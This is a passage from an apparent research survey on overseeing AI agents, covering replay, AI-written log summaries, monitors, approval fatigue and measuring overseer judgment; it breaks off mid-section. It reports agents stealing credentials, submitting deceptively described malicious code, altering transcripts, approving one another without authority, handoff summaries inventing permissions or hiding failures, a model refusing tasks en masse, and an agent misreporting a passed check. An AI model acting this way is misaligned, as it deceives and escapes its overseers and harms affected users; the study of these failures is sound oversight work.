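For an unsafe agent, the difference affects what the overseer should do next. Suppose replacing e5 with a step that writes only totals prevents the leak in three of five continuations, and in the other two the agent follows the planted note and puts the rows back. Suppose also that replacing e8 with a step that overwrites the file with totals prevents the leak in all five, and that the leak always occurs with either placebo. Causal repair is then +60 points at e5 and +100 at e8. The overseer should correct the file at e8 to stop this leak, but has to deal with the note at e3 to prevent the next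 one.

Sometimes the evidence does not identify a single cause. In *CARE* (2026), a system for improving customer-service agents, developers replay confirmed failures where feasible, changing the model, its instructions and its tools separately. If this does not isolate the cause, they keep the label "multi-cause" or "unknown" so that the model does not learn to work around a fault in a tool.

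## Can AI-written summaries of agent behaviour be trusted?

Overseers use replay and failure attribution to examine a run that somebody already suspects. When hundreds of agents work for days, an overseer must first find which runs and events matter, and often needs another AI to read the record and report back. The largest documented example of this appears to be Wijk and colleagues' investigation of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face. The investigators included Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

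### How AI agents read 1,300 transcripts

OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million entries from the message board the agents had used. Most entries were fragments of files. The entries came to about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages once the fragments were reassembled.

The investigators left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These analysis agents often managed large trees of sub-agents. The work used about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI provided free, and went roughly as follows:

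1. For each of twelve questions, such as whether an agent had tried to alert a human, the model went through every transcript in sections. It listed the relevant entries, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5.
2. An analysis agent read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others, looked up the surrounding text and wrote a report.
3. Analysis agents traced messages on the board to the agents that had written and read them, because most messages made little sense without that context.
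4. The investigators read many messages and parts of transcripts themselves. Analysis agents had picked out most of these passages, but some were random.

Tracing also showed whether the evidence was complete. The investigators initially had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They drew 100 random messages from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators could match only three of those to an author in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and matched 25% to an author. It then supplied a much larger set of transcripts. In a new sample of 100 messages, the analysis agents found the exact action that produced each of 93 messages and the likely author of another six.

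The larger set of transcripts substantially changed the investigators' account. Even the most careful reading of the first 285 could not have made up for the missing ones. The agents had also altered small parts of some transcripts, and an early sweep for deception did not detect the changes.

### What the AI analysts got wrong

The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages of reports. Wijk and colleagues found them hard to understand, and the most important findings often did not stand out. The researchers checked what they could, but had to rely substantially on the agents' conclusions.

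Some of the errors the investigators caught were simple. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The sweep for agents that considered alerting humans returned ten cases, of which only three to six were genuine. A message database built by AI contained about 110,000 messages, although the board held only about 70,000 messages and files. The investigators think this was mostly because the database included messages that agents had tried and failed to post.

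A summary that adopts the viewpoint of the agent it describes is harder to spot than one with a wrong count, which is easy to correct once somebody checks the original record. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a description that made it look harmless. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators asked another analysis agent to review the episode, and it suggested that the first may have overstated the problem, because the agent that submitted the change had received approval from the message board. That approval came from other agents, which had no authority to give it.

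The investigators found no outright lie in either account. They worry that the anecdotes in their own report may be too charitable to the agents or make them look more impressive and better coordinated than they were.

The same thing could happen in the auditor case. A summary might read, "The agent reconciled the invoices, included every row as the vendor note requested, and sent the report to the approved auditor." Every statement is true, but an overseer could easily mistake the vendor's request for permission, when only the user had the right to decide what the auditor received.

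The investigators also had no protection against an AI analyst that deliberately misled them. GPT-5.6 Sol did the analysis, and about 5% of the agents involved in the incident were running the same model. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they are not confident they would have. Checking more of the passages it selected would not solve this problem, because a deceptive analyst could leave out the incriminating ones.

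Better prompts reduced some of these problems, but the investigators still believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. They also say that nobody could have done a similar investigation in six days without AI. Without an AI summary, an overseer with this much material would usually leave most of the record unread.

### Summaries that agents write for themselves

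Sometimes the agent under supervision writes the summary itself, as when agents on long tasks write handoff summaries of what has happened and what the next stage of the work may or may not do. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) measured how often these summaries contain rules that nobody gave. An unsupported restriction appeared in 1.2–2.4% of readable summaries, and an unsupported permission in 0.1–1.3%. The true rates may be higher, because AI readers checked only the summaries that an automatic rule had flagged. The rates also depend heavily on the model. One small model, gpt-oss-20b, wrote 27 of the 30 unsupported permissions in the main test runs.

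The paper also cites an OpenAI report on summaries that contained instructions to hide failures or invent missing data. During training, OpenAI flagged such instructions in 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's. OpenAI says better grading lowered the rate in later runs.

Even a rare false permission matters if the overseer relies on the same text as the agent. Suppose the auditor agent's handoff summary wrongly says the user approved sending all rows. The agent working on the next stage sends them, and an overseer who checks the action against the summary finds nothing wrong. The overseer would need to check the user's original message to find the mistake.

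### Asking narrower questions

An earlier study by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave AI a much smaller role in the analysis. It covered 6,390 transcripts from nine models that each attempted 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times. The researchers first read a sample of failed runs. They then measured the length of transcripts and messages, counted tool calls and searched for particular phrases. For a subset of the transcripts, they also had GPT-4.1 check whether each message contained a given statement, such as a claim that the task was impossible.

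The pass rates did not reveal that one model had hardly attempted the task in about 30% of its transcripts. These transcripts were around 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". The model usually submitted these refusals as answers, using a tool that it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. A summary based on tool calls alone might have described a persistent agent that kept guessing wrong. The researchers noticed the refusals by reading transcripts, and used simple counts and phrase searches to find out how common they were.

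The researchers found GPT-4.1 more reliable when it scanned one message at a time than when it scanned a whole transcript. This fits the argument in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) that looking for a specific behaviour in a limited passage is far easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps. The paper makes this argument in response to the objection that using AI to read logs only shifts the reliability problem to the AI reading them. It adds that even imperfect log analysis is worthwhile.

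That argument is strongest for behaviour visible in a single passage, such as a refusal. It is weaker for cumulative violations such as the one in the auditor case, where a scanner that reads each message separately could flag none of the eight events.

A scan can also find nothing because there was little text to read. The institute's scans covered only the comments that models wrote alongside their actions, not their tool calls or reasoning. One of the newest models triggered almost none of the scans, but more than 75% of its comments were empty. The phrase search found a usage-policy flag in 31% of that model's transcripts. The institute therefore recommends checking results by several methods. According to *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), much of the knowledge about how to do this still exists mainly in blog posts and internal reports.

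### Keeping the original evidence

A summary can report a result correctly and still be wrong about what the result means. In one test, a coding agent reported that a live connection to an outside service had passed all four checks, but the program had reused a stored response and never contacted the service. The execution record listed the source of the response, so anyone who checked the claim against the record could have seen the mistake.

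This example comes from Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, who propose a way to organise the record without rewriting it. Their Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph is meant to help a monitor, which is a second AI model, find decisions that the user should check. An ordinary program builds the graph by fixed rules, without a language model:

1. It divides the run into evidence units. Each paragraph of the agent's messages is one unit, and so is each tool call together with its result. Every unit keeps its original text, an identifier and its position in the run.
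2. It groups units into behaviours. A behaviour connects something the user asked for with the actions the agent took and what it reported back. The program relies on explicit links, such as replies and the identifiers of tool calls.
3. It groups behaviours into tasks. It then records which task came after which, and where one task explicitly refers to an earlier one.

The monitor receives the behaviours sorted by task, with the original text of each unit. The most recent task is labelled "Current" and the others "History". The monitor then describes the decision that most needs the user's attention and cites one or two units as evidence.

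The program treats source code similarly. In code, a behaviour consists of a condition, an operation and a result, and the relations show which functions call one another or pass data on. The monitor chooses files from a ranked list, then receives the functions that match the written requirements, the functions directly connected to them, and the relevant passages of the requirements.

In the auditor case, the graph would put the user's restriction and all eight events under the same task, and a good monitor would cite e5 and e8. The overseer could open both events and see the raw rows and the recipient. But the relations in a recorded run connect tasks, not files, so the overseer would still need data lineage to trace the rows in report.csv to the invoice table.

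The view also leaves out some information, including user messages that the program cannot connect to any behaviour. If the agent completely ignored a message, the monitor might never see that message.

### Better at finding evidence than at understanding it

Sun and colleagues tested the graph with eight models on AgentMonBench, a benchmark of three sets of 100 software tasks. In SpecGAP, they deleted requirements from a program's documentation, and the monitor had to find the behaviour that the documentation no longer covered. In SilentSwap, they changed five documented behaviours in each program without making any existing test fail. FeedbackTrace uses real coding sessions that stop just before the user objected to something the agent had done, and the monitor had to identify the decision behind the objection.

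The table gives averages over the eight models, on a scale from 0 to 1. "Original" means the monitor worked from the raw session log or searched the code directly.

| Test set | Finding the evidence: original | Finding the evidence: graph | Identifying the decision or change: original | Identifying the decision or change: graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| SilentSwap | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
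| FeedbackTrace | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

The graph improved 67 of 72 scores across nine measures and eight models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash became slightly worse at identifying the deleted requirements and at asking useful questions about them. GPT-5.6 Terra became slightly worse at describing the disputed decisions in FeedbackTrace and at supporting its descriptions. GPT-5.6 Sol was no better at explaining the changes in SilentSwap.

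The graph improved the models' ability to find evidence much more than their ability to explain what had changed, especially in SilentSwap. Sun and colleagues examined the failures of three models that used the graph. The monitor already had the relevant evidence in roughly 70% to 80% of the failures on the two code sets and in every failure on FeedbackTrace. All eight models ran with reasoning switched off or set to low, so they might interpret the evidence better at higher settings.

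Three models working from the original logs cited a correct piece of evidence in 67% of FeedbackTrace cases in the shortest third of sessions, but in only 42% in the longest third. The graph raised the figure for the longest sessions by about 11 percentage points.

The main tests included only cases that contained something to find, so Sun and colleagues ran another in which half the cases contained nothing. On real coding sessions, GPT-5.6 Luna with the graph flagged 94% of the cases that deserved the user's attention, but also 84% of those that did not. The graph helped GLM-5.3 flag more of the cases that deserved attention (54%, up from 46% with the original logs) and fewer of those that did not (16%, down from 36%). But an overseer would still have to choose between a monitor that flags nearly everything and one that misses almost half of what matters.

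### Following a claim back to the record

These failures suggest several checks on any summary an overseer relies on. First, every claim should link to the entries that support it. In the auditor case, "report.csv contains raw rows" should link to e5, and "the user allowed only totals" should link to the user's own message, not to a handoff summary.

A program can confirm that a linked entry exists and that a quotation matches it, but someone still has to judge whether the entry supports the claim. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, concludes that even detailed logs may not provide enough evidence for a claim.

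The making of AgentMonBench gives some idea of how often an AI's choice of evidence needs correcting. A model drafted the evidence for each disputed decision in FeedbackTrace, and human reviewers changed its selection in 36 of 100 sessions. For SilentSwap, where tests had already established what had changed, models drafted explanations of the changes, and reviewers revised the meaning of only 14 of 500. Links to evidence therefore probably need the most checking in real sessions, where nothing else establishes the answer.

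Links help only if the overseer opens them and recognises the problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, people missed small but important errors in a list of steps with summaries between them.

### Making gaps visible

A summary should state what is missing from the record. Wijk and colleagues estimate that their final transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. Some transcripts stopped early, and others had lost recent activity when the system reset. If e5 were missing from the auditor agent's log, a summary should state that the contents of report.csv are unknown, instead of stating only that the agent prepared a report and sent it to an approved recipient.

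Estimates in a summary also need to be labelled as estimates. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed them from moments when an agent had seen the time. In a test on about 139,000 known times, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours off. An error of a few minutes could matter in the auditor case, where the leak depends on the order of writing and sending.

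The summary should also say which parts of the analysis nobody checked. In the report by Wijk and colleagues, an analysis agent classified 97 of 100 agents as joining the attack partly to learn about or gain access to the program that scored their tasks. The investigators warn that they had no time to inspect these classifications in detail. They also name the sweeps whose results they did not have time to read. Otherwise, readers could assume that those sweeps had found nothing.

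### Looking for what the summary left out

Links let an overseer check what a summary includes, but not what it omits. To find omissions, the overseer can pick random entries from the original record and check whether the summary accounts for them. Sampling from a separate record is even better, as the investigators did when they used the message board to test whether their transcripts were complete.

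Random sampling works well for finding common omissions. If an overseer reads 300 random entries that the summary left out and none of them matters, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the omitted entries do. But 1% of 1.2 million omitted entries is 12,000, and the sample would almost certainly miss a single decisive one.

Rare and serious events therefore need a targeted search, preferably by an ordinary program. For the auditor task, a program could list every message and file sent to the auditor, whatever the summary includes. The list would include e8 even if an AI had classed it as routine.

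### A second reader who starts from the record

A second reading is useful only if it is independent of the first. In the human review of AgentMonBench's answers, the second reviewer did not see the first reviewer's labels or notes. The two agreed on 92% to 94% of the items, and their disagreements showed which answers needed another look.

The second analysis agent in the Hugging Face investigation was a less useful check because it accepted the attacking agents' approval of one another. A person or a different model would be a better second reader, preferably one not involved in the incident. This reader should read the original entries before the first summary and have the user's rules to hand, so as not to judge the agent by the agent's own standards.

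The overseer can start by reading the entries on which the two accounts disagree. Even where the accounts agree, both readers may have missed the same thing, particularly if they worked from the same incomplete set of transcripts.

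## Why do overseers approve without checking, and how can it be measured?

A short, accurate account of a violation helps only if the overseer reads it before approving the action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked permission to run commands. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it.

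Overseers may approve a request without checking it because they trust automated recommendations, they have grown used to approval prompts, real violations are rare, or checking seems to take more effort than it is worth. The approval looks the same in each case, so counting approvals is not enough to tell whether an overseer is exercising judgment.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. An agent's request for approval is also a kind of suggestion, because the agent has already chosen the action. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points to a related bias called anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own.

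Explanations might reduce unchecked approval, since a person could notice that the AI's reasons make no sense. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 1,626 people, who judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Explanations had improved people's accuracy in earlier studies, but the AI in those studies was so much more accurate than the people that simply agreeing with it more often would have raised their scores. In one of them, people correctly classified 51% of hotel reviews as genuine or fake on their own and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone classified 87% correctly.

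Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was only about as accurate as people. On these cases, explanations did not significantly improve on showing the AI's confidence. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

A pilot study suggests that overseers may approve without checking when an explanation shows only the evidence for the AI's answer. The study's explanations highlighted the words that supported that answer, so a reader could stop at a favourable first sentence and miss a negative ending. People over-relied less when the display also highlighted words that supported the opposite answer. In the auditor case, "the auditor is an approved recipient" is a true reason to send report.csv, but an overseer who stops there doesn't learn what the file contains.

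### Habituation to prompts

People who see many harmless prompts learn to click through them. This is often called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. This figure alone does not prove carelessness, because an overseer who checked every request would also approve 97% of them if 3% were unsafe. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they are willing to refuse it. But people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the difference between the two rates does not reliably show that they check plans more carefully than permission prompts.

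The experiment with a planted command is better evidence, because every approval was a mistake. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of this drop could reflect differences between testers, since those who got through more prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. Fatigue also cannot explain most failures, because about 83% of testers approved the command even early on.

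The testers had little reason to be careful, because they were not working on their own projects and did not know the study was measuring their approvals. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since it used the results to justify making its automatic check the default. The experiment shows that people can approve obvious dangers at a very high rate, but the rate may be lower when their own files are at risk.

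Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of AI agents misusing their access to files, for example by overwriting, deleting or leaking them. The user's review, or lack of one, contributed to 105 of these cases. In 80 of the 105, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt did not show what the command would do. Some cases involved both.

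A prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains. Studying the prompt for longer would not reveal the danger, so the overseer needs better information as well as more attention. Counts of published reports do not measure how often automatic approval causes harm, because people rarely publish a report when nothing goes wrong.

### Rare violations

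If one request in 1,000 is unsafe, an overseer who approves everything is right 99.9% of the time. They may go weeks without getting an unsafe request, and every harmless approval reinforces the habit of approving without checking.

Overseers also get out of practice when problems are rare. Mitchell and colleagues draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "irony of automation": as a system handles more of the work, people lose the skills and awareness they need for the cases it can't handle. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they train agents, careless approvals could reward agents for writing confident summaries that are easy to skim. This is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues do not test it.

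### When checking does not seem worth it

An overseer who knows the odds may decide not to check. A simple calculation shows why. Checking is worthwhile if:

`p × q × L > k`

Checking a request is worthwhile only if pqL > k, where p is the chance that the request is unsafe, q is the chance that a check would reveal this, L is the loss from approving an unsafe request, and k is the time the check takes, with L measured in the same units. Suppose one request in 1,000 is unsafe, and a two-minute check catches 80% of unsafe requests. Checking is then worthwhile only if an unsafe approval would lose the overseer more than about 42 hours. If a better display cuts the check to ten seconds, the threshold falls to about three and a half hours.

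The overseer may also bear little of the loss from a bad approval. In the auditor case, the leak harms the company and its vendors, but the overseer would have to spend the two minutes checking.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested a theory of this kind in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. The researchers measured overreliance, or how often people agreed with the AI when it was wrong.

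Explanations made no difference to overreliance in easy mazes. In harder mazes, which took more effort to solve alone, people who received explanations over-relied less than those who saw only the AI's answer. Overreliance also fell when the explanations were easier to understand and when a correct answer paid more.

Earlier studies may have had disappointing results because an explanation saves little work if someone has to read the whole passage to check it. The same could be true of approving a plan, since a one-line reason helps an overseer little if they have to search the full log to verify it.

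Another approach is to make people think before they can accept the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested such measures, called cognitive forcing functions. One made people wait before they saw the AI's explanation. These measures reduced overreliance significantly more than simple explanations did.

These designs also had drawbacks. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, people relied less on the AI's correct answers as well as its wrong ones, and did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. People with a high "need for cognition", who tend to enjoy demanding thought, benefited disproportionately. An overseer who faces hundreds of prompts a day would have a strong incentive to switch such a feature off.

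Explanations therefore seem to reduce overreliance when they make checking easier, and forcing people to think can reduce it further. But easier checking may not be enough. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, a later paper on agents, the interface saved people time without making them more accurate, perhaps because they finished sooner instead of checking more.

### Rules that put off the decision

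Setting rules in advance could spare overseers many prompts. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond them.

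Participants in one group decided on every action. For another group, an AI model allowed eight actions and asked the participant about the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones. Participants in the last group set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

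| Who decides | Overreaching actions shown to participants | Approved when shown | Carried out, including automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, for every action | 238 | 40.3% | 40.3% |
| An AI model first, then the participant | 308 | 46.1% | 46.1% |
| The participant's own rules first | 199 | 66.8% | 60.4% |

The rules gave weaker protection mainly because participants left most decisions for later. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved most of the overreaching actions when asked. Some also approved actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take, in 24 of the 56 cases where one came up for approval.

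The comparison of approval rates is exploratory. People who chose "never" did not see the corresponding prompts, so the 66.8% leaves out many of those most likely to refuse. Even counting the automatic blocks, 60.4% of all overreaching actions in this group went ahead, so this selection does not explain the whole difference. Yan did not collect participants' reasons, so the cause is unclear. Participants in all three groups reported high control, which suggests that feeling in control is a poor guide to how well a system protects them.

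Participants who decided on every action approved 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of the overreaching ones, so the study does not show that they approved blindly. They took about eight seconds per decision, and no real money or data was at stake. Some may also have welcomed an action that Yan counted as overreach. Between 84% and 100% of participants who saw a request to phone the airport about the flight approved it, compared with 21% to 48% for a public post about the user's travels.

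### Oversight as a limited capacity

If every prompt uses up some of the overseer's attention, asking about more actions could make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this in a simulation. The results do not come from human overseers. The model assumes that the overseer's reliability r, which is the chance of catching a dangerous action, falls with the number of earlier reviews ℓ:

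`r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))`

C is the overseer's capacity. When C is 25, the overseer catches every dangerous action for the first 25 reviews. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20% after 65 reviews.

Turan applied this model to 125 actions by coding agents, many of them deliberately hard to judge. An AI model scored the risk of each action, and the simulated overseer reviewed those that scored above a threshold. A low threshold overloads the overseer, while a high one lets too many dangerous actions through without review.

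| Overseer's capacity | Share of actions reviewed at the safest setting | Dangerous actions that get through at that setting | Dangerous actions that get through if the overseer reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding a dangerous action among many harmless ones. Suppose the overseer's capacity is 25 reviews and the system sends the overseer about 88% of harmless actions. After 50 harmless actions, the overseer has reviewed about 44 and has roughly a 40% chance of missing the dangerous one. If the system sends only about 26% of harmless actions, the overseer has reviewed 13 and still catches the dangerous one.

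These results follow from the assumed decline in reliability, which the human evidence only partly supports. Anthropic's testers did get worse with more prompts, but even early on they caught only about 17% of dangerous commands, less than the model's 20% for an exhausted overseer. Turan acknowledges that assuming a perfect start is optimistic. In Yan's experiment, people who saw 10 prompts refused a slightly smaller share of overreaching actions than those who saw 18, so there was no sign that fewer prompts helped in such a short session. The model gives a good reason to measure fatigue, but its percentages don't show how many prompts a real overseer can handle.

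### Separating judgment from a readiness to refuse

Signal detection theory uses an overseer's approval rates for unsafe and legitimate plans to separate their ability to recognise violations from a general tendency to refuse.

Let H be the share of unsafe requests the overseer refuses and F the share of harmless requests they refuse:

- `H = 1 − unsafe approval rate`
- `F = 1 − legitimate approval rate`

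Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", measures how well the overseer tells the two kinds apart. The criterion, c, measures how readily they refuse in general:

- `d′ = z(H) − z(F)`
- `c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]`

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is about 0.84, and z(0.2) is about −0.84. A d′ of 0 means the overseer refuses unsafe requests as often as harmless ones. The overseer tends to approve if c is positive and to refuse if it is negative.

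Here are four invented overseers:

| Overseer | Refuses unsafe requests | Refuses harmless requests | d′ | c | Correct if half of requests are unsafe | Correct if 1% are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 80% | 20% | 1.7 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| Lenient | 50% | 5% | 1.6 | 0.8 | 73% | 95% |
| Strict | 95% | 50% | 1.6 | −0.8 | 73% | 50% |
| Rubber-stamping | 5% | 5% | 0 | 1.6 | 50% | 94% |

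The balanced, lenient and strict overseers are about equally good at recognising violations but differ in how readily they refuse. Accuracy, shown in the last column, is misleading when violations are rare. The rubber-stamping overseer is correct almost as often as the lenient one and more often than the balanced one, although its lower d′ shows that it is worse at recognising violations.

The best criterion depends on how common violations are and how bad each kind of mistake is. If one request in 1,000 is unsafe, a neutral criterion of 0 is best only when approving an unsafe request is about 1,000 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. If it is less bad than that, it makes sense to lean towards approval. An overseer can therefore have good reasons to approve nearly everything, but their d′ should still be well above 0.

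The formulas have practical limits. If an overseer refuses every unsafe request in a test, z(H) is infinite. A common correction adds half a refusal to the count and one request to the total, so 20 refusals out of 20 become 20.5 out of 21, or about 98%. The formulas also assume that the overseer's impressions of unsafe and harmless requests follow normal curves with equal spread.

A d′ near 0 can mean that the overseer didn't look or that the screen didn't show enough to judge the plan. An overseer who sees only "send report.csv to the auditor" can't tell whether the file contains totals or raw rows, however carefully they look. To find out which explanation is right, a researcher could give other overseers the same screen with plenty of time and a reward for correct answers. If they do no better, the screen probably lacks the information they need.

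The measures also depend on who decides what is unsafe. Turan had three AI personas label the same 125 actions, and they agreed only moderately. The "pragmatic" persona labeled 87 actions safe, and the "cautious" one 45. Test cases should therefore include a clear rule from the user, such as "summary totals only", so that disagreement about acceptable risk does not count as an error.

### Whether confidence is a useful warning

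Overseers can also report how confident they are in each decision. They are well calibrated if their confidence matches how often they are right. To measure calibration, a researcher groups decisions by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. If an overseer reports 90% confidence in 50 decisions and gets 35 right, their accuracy is 70%, so they are overconfident by 20 percentage points.

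Good calibration alone does not identify doubtful decisions. An overseer who is right 94% of the time and always reports 94% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use that confidence to choose which decisions to check again. Comparing average confidence in correct and incorrect decisions is therefore also useful. Hossain and colleagues also measured calibration in their study of approval screens, in which 80 volunteers made 960 decisions.

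### Planted test cases

The unsafe approval rate is hard to measure in everyday use because nobody knows the correct answer to every request, and real violations may be too rare. An organisation can instead plant requests whose correct answers it knows, as in Anthropic's experiment. Mitchell and colleagues call these canaries and suggest giving overseers who miss them a break, a different task or more training. The planted action must not run even if the overseer approves it.

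Estimating how often an overseer approves violations takes more than a few tests. If an overseer approves 4 of 20 planted violations, the estimated rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 44%. At one planted violation per working day, even those 20 tests would take about a month. Planting violations more often would be faster, but it would make them seem more common than they are, which could temporarily make the overseer more careful.

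An obviously destructive command tests whether the overseer is paying attention at all, but not whether they can spot a cumulative violation like the one in the auditor case, where the last step looks harmless. The planted cases should also include harmless requests that look alarming, such as the command in Turan's collection that deletes `node_modules`, a folder of downloaded code that a developer can easily download again.

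Mitchell and colleagues also propose watching for indirect signs of rubber-stamping. For example, review times might fall while approval rates stay the same, or overseers might stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. These signs are easy to track but ambiguous, because an experienced overseer may have become faster. Overseers who know they are being timed can also leave a request open without reading it. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this problem and warn that employers could misuse such monitoring to evaluate workers' performance.

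### Do AI overseers escape the problem?

AI overseers do not seem to tire the way human overseers do. In Anthropic's experiment, an automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its performance did not fall as sessions got longer. It blocked 800 commands that testers approved. As the software developer Simon Willison points out, the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Testers would have been little help with those 116 commands, since they refused only 6.

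But the 89% is only a hit rate, and a check that blocked every command would score 100%. To compare the automatic check's sensitivity with people's, we would also need to know how often each refused harmless commands in the same test.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often five AI overseers accepted wrong recommendations and how often they rejected correct ones. Another AI recommended restaurants that were supposed to meet several criteria. In one task, the user wanted a French restaurant in Nashville with low prices, good food and good service, and the wrong recommendation was too expensive. The overseer always had access to a customer review that revealed the problem.

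The researchers kept the recommendations and reviews the same but varied the procedural trace, an account of how the first AI had supposedly reached its answer. Some overseers' prompts had no trace. Others had a short summary, a detailed check of each criterion, or a detailed check with an added claim that the first AI had verified the criterion the wrong restaurant failed. The 19 tasks produced 4,551 usable judgments.

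One might expect an impressive trace to make the overseers more gullible. Instead, they continued to catch nearly every error but rejected more correct recommendations:

| Trace | Wrong recommendations rejected | Correct recommendations rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Short summary | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed check | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
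| Detailed check with the extra claim | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

Sensitivity hardly changed, but the criterion moved towards rejection. Accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, which could easily look like a loss of ability.

These figures come from tests in which the reviews did not name the restaurant they described. In about 60% of their stated reasons for wrongly rejecting a recommendation, the overseers said they could not match a review to a restaurant. Adding the names eliminated that complaint and greatly reduced false alarms, but three of the five models still rejected more correct recommendations as the trace became more detailed. The two Claude models barely reacted to the trace after the names were added.

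A model's confidence did not always help identify its errors. Qwen3-Next-80B's confidence averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a correct recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one. Gemma 3 27B's confidence was more informative, averaging 75.6 and 91.3 in the same two cases.

Extra false alarms may be acceptable if missed errors do enough harm. The overseers missed 1.4% of wrong recommendations without a trace and none with a detailed one. Chen, Zheng and colleagues calculate that if half the recommendations are wrong, the detailed trace is worthwhile when a missed error is at least 15 times as bad as a false alarm. If only 1% are wrong, a missed error would have to be about 1,500 times as bad, assuming the same rates of misses and false alarms. If the false alarms go to a human overseer, they also give that person more prompts to review.

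The evidence of each error was always in view during the experiment, so the results do not show that AI overseers resist deception in general. In the auditor case, the equivalent would be putting the raw rows and the user's restriction on the same page. An elaborate trace might be more persuasive if the overseer had to search for the rows. The experiment also did not test people on these tasks, so it cannot show whether they would react the same way.

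An accurate AI overseer also offers little protection if a person can approve the actions it flags without checking them. In Yan's experiment, the AI model referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants, who approved them 46% of the time. Anthropic's automatic check blocks a dangerous command and has the agent look for another way to proceed, but it sometimes asks the user for permission, and then the result again depends on whether the user checks.

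## Which ways of presenting the evidence improve decisions?

An overseer who reads the evidence before deciding can still misjudge it. In 2026, two research groups tested whether better displays help. One asked people to check the answers of a web-browsing agent, and the other asked them to approve or refuse an agent's next action. Reorganised displays saved time in both studies. Decisions improved most clearly when the display showed facts that an ordinary prompt leaves out. There is weaker evidence that arranging the same facts better also improves decisions.

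### Errors people missed in a list of steps

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* describes three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The employees used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. Its ordinary display shows the plan, every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

In the first study, each participant supervised three tasks at once and could step in at any time. Even so, many of the completed attempts ended with a wrong result:

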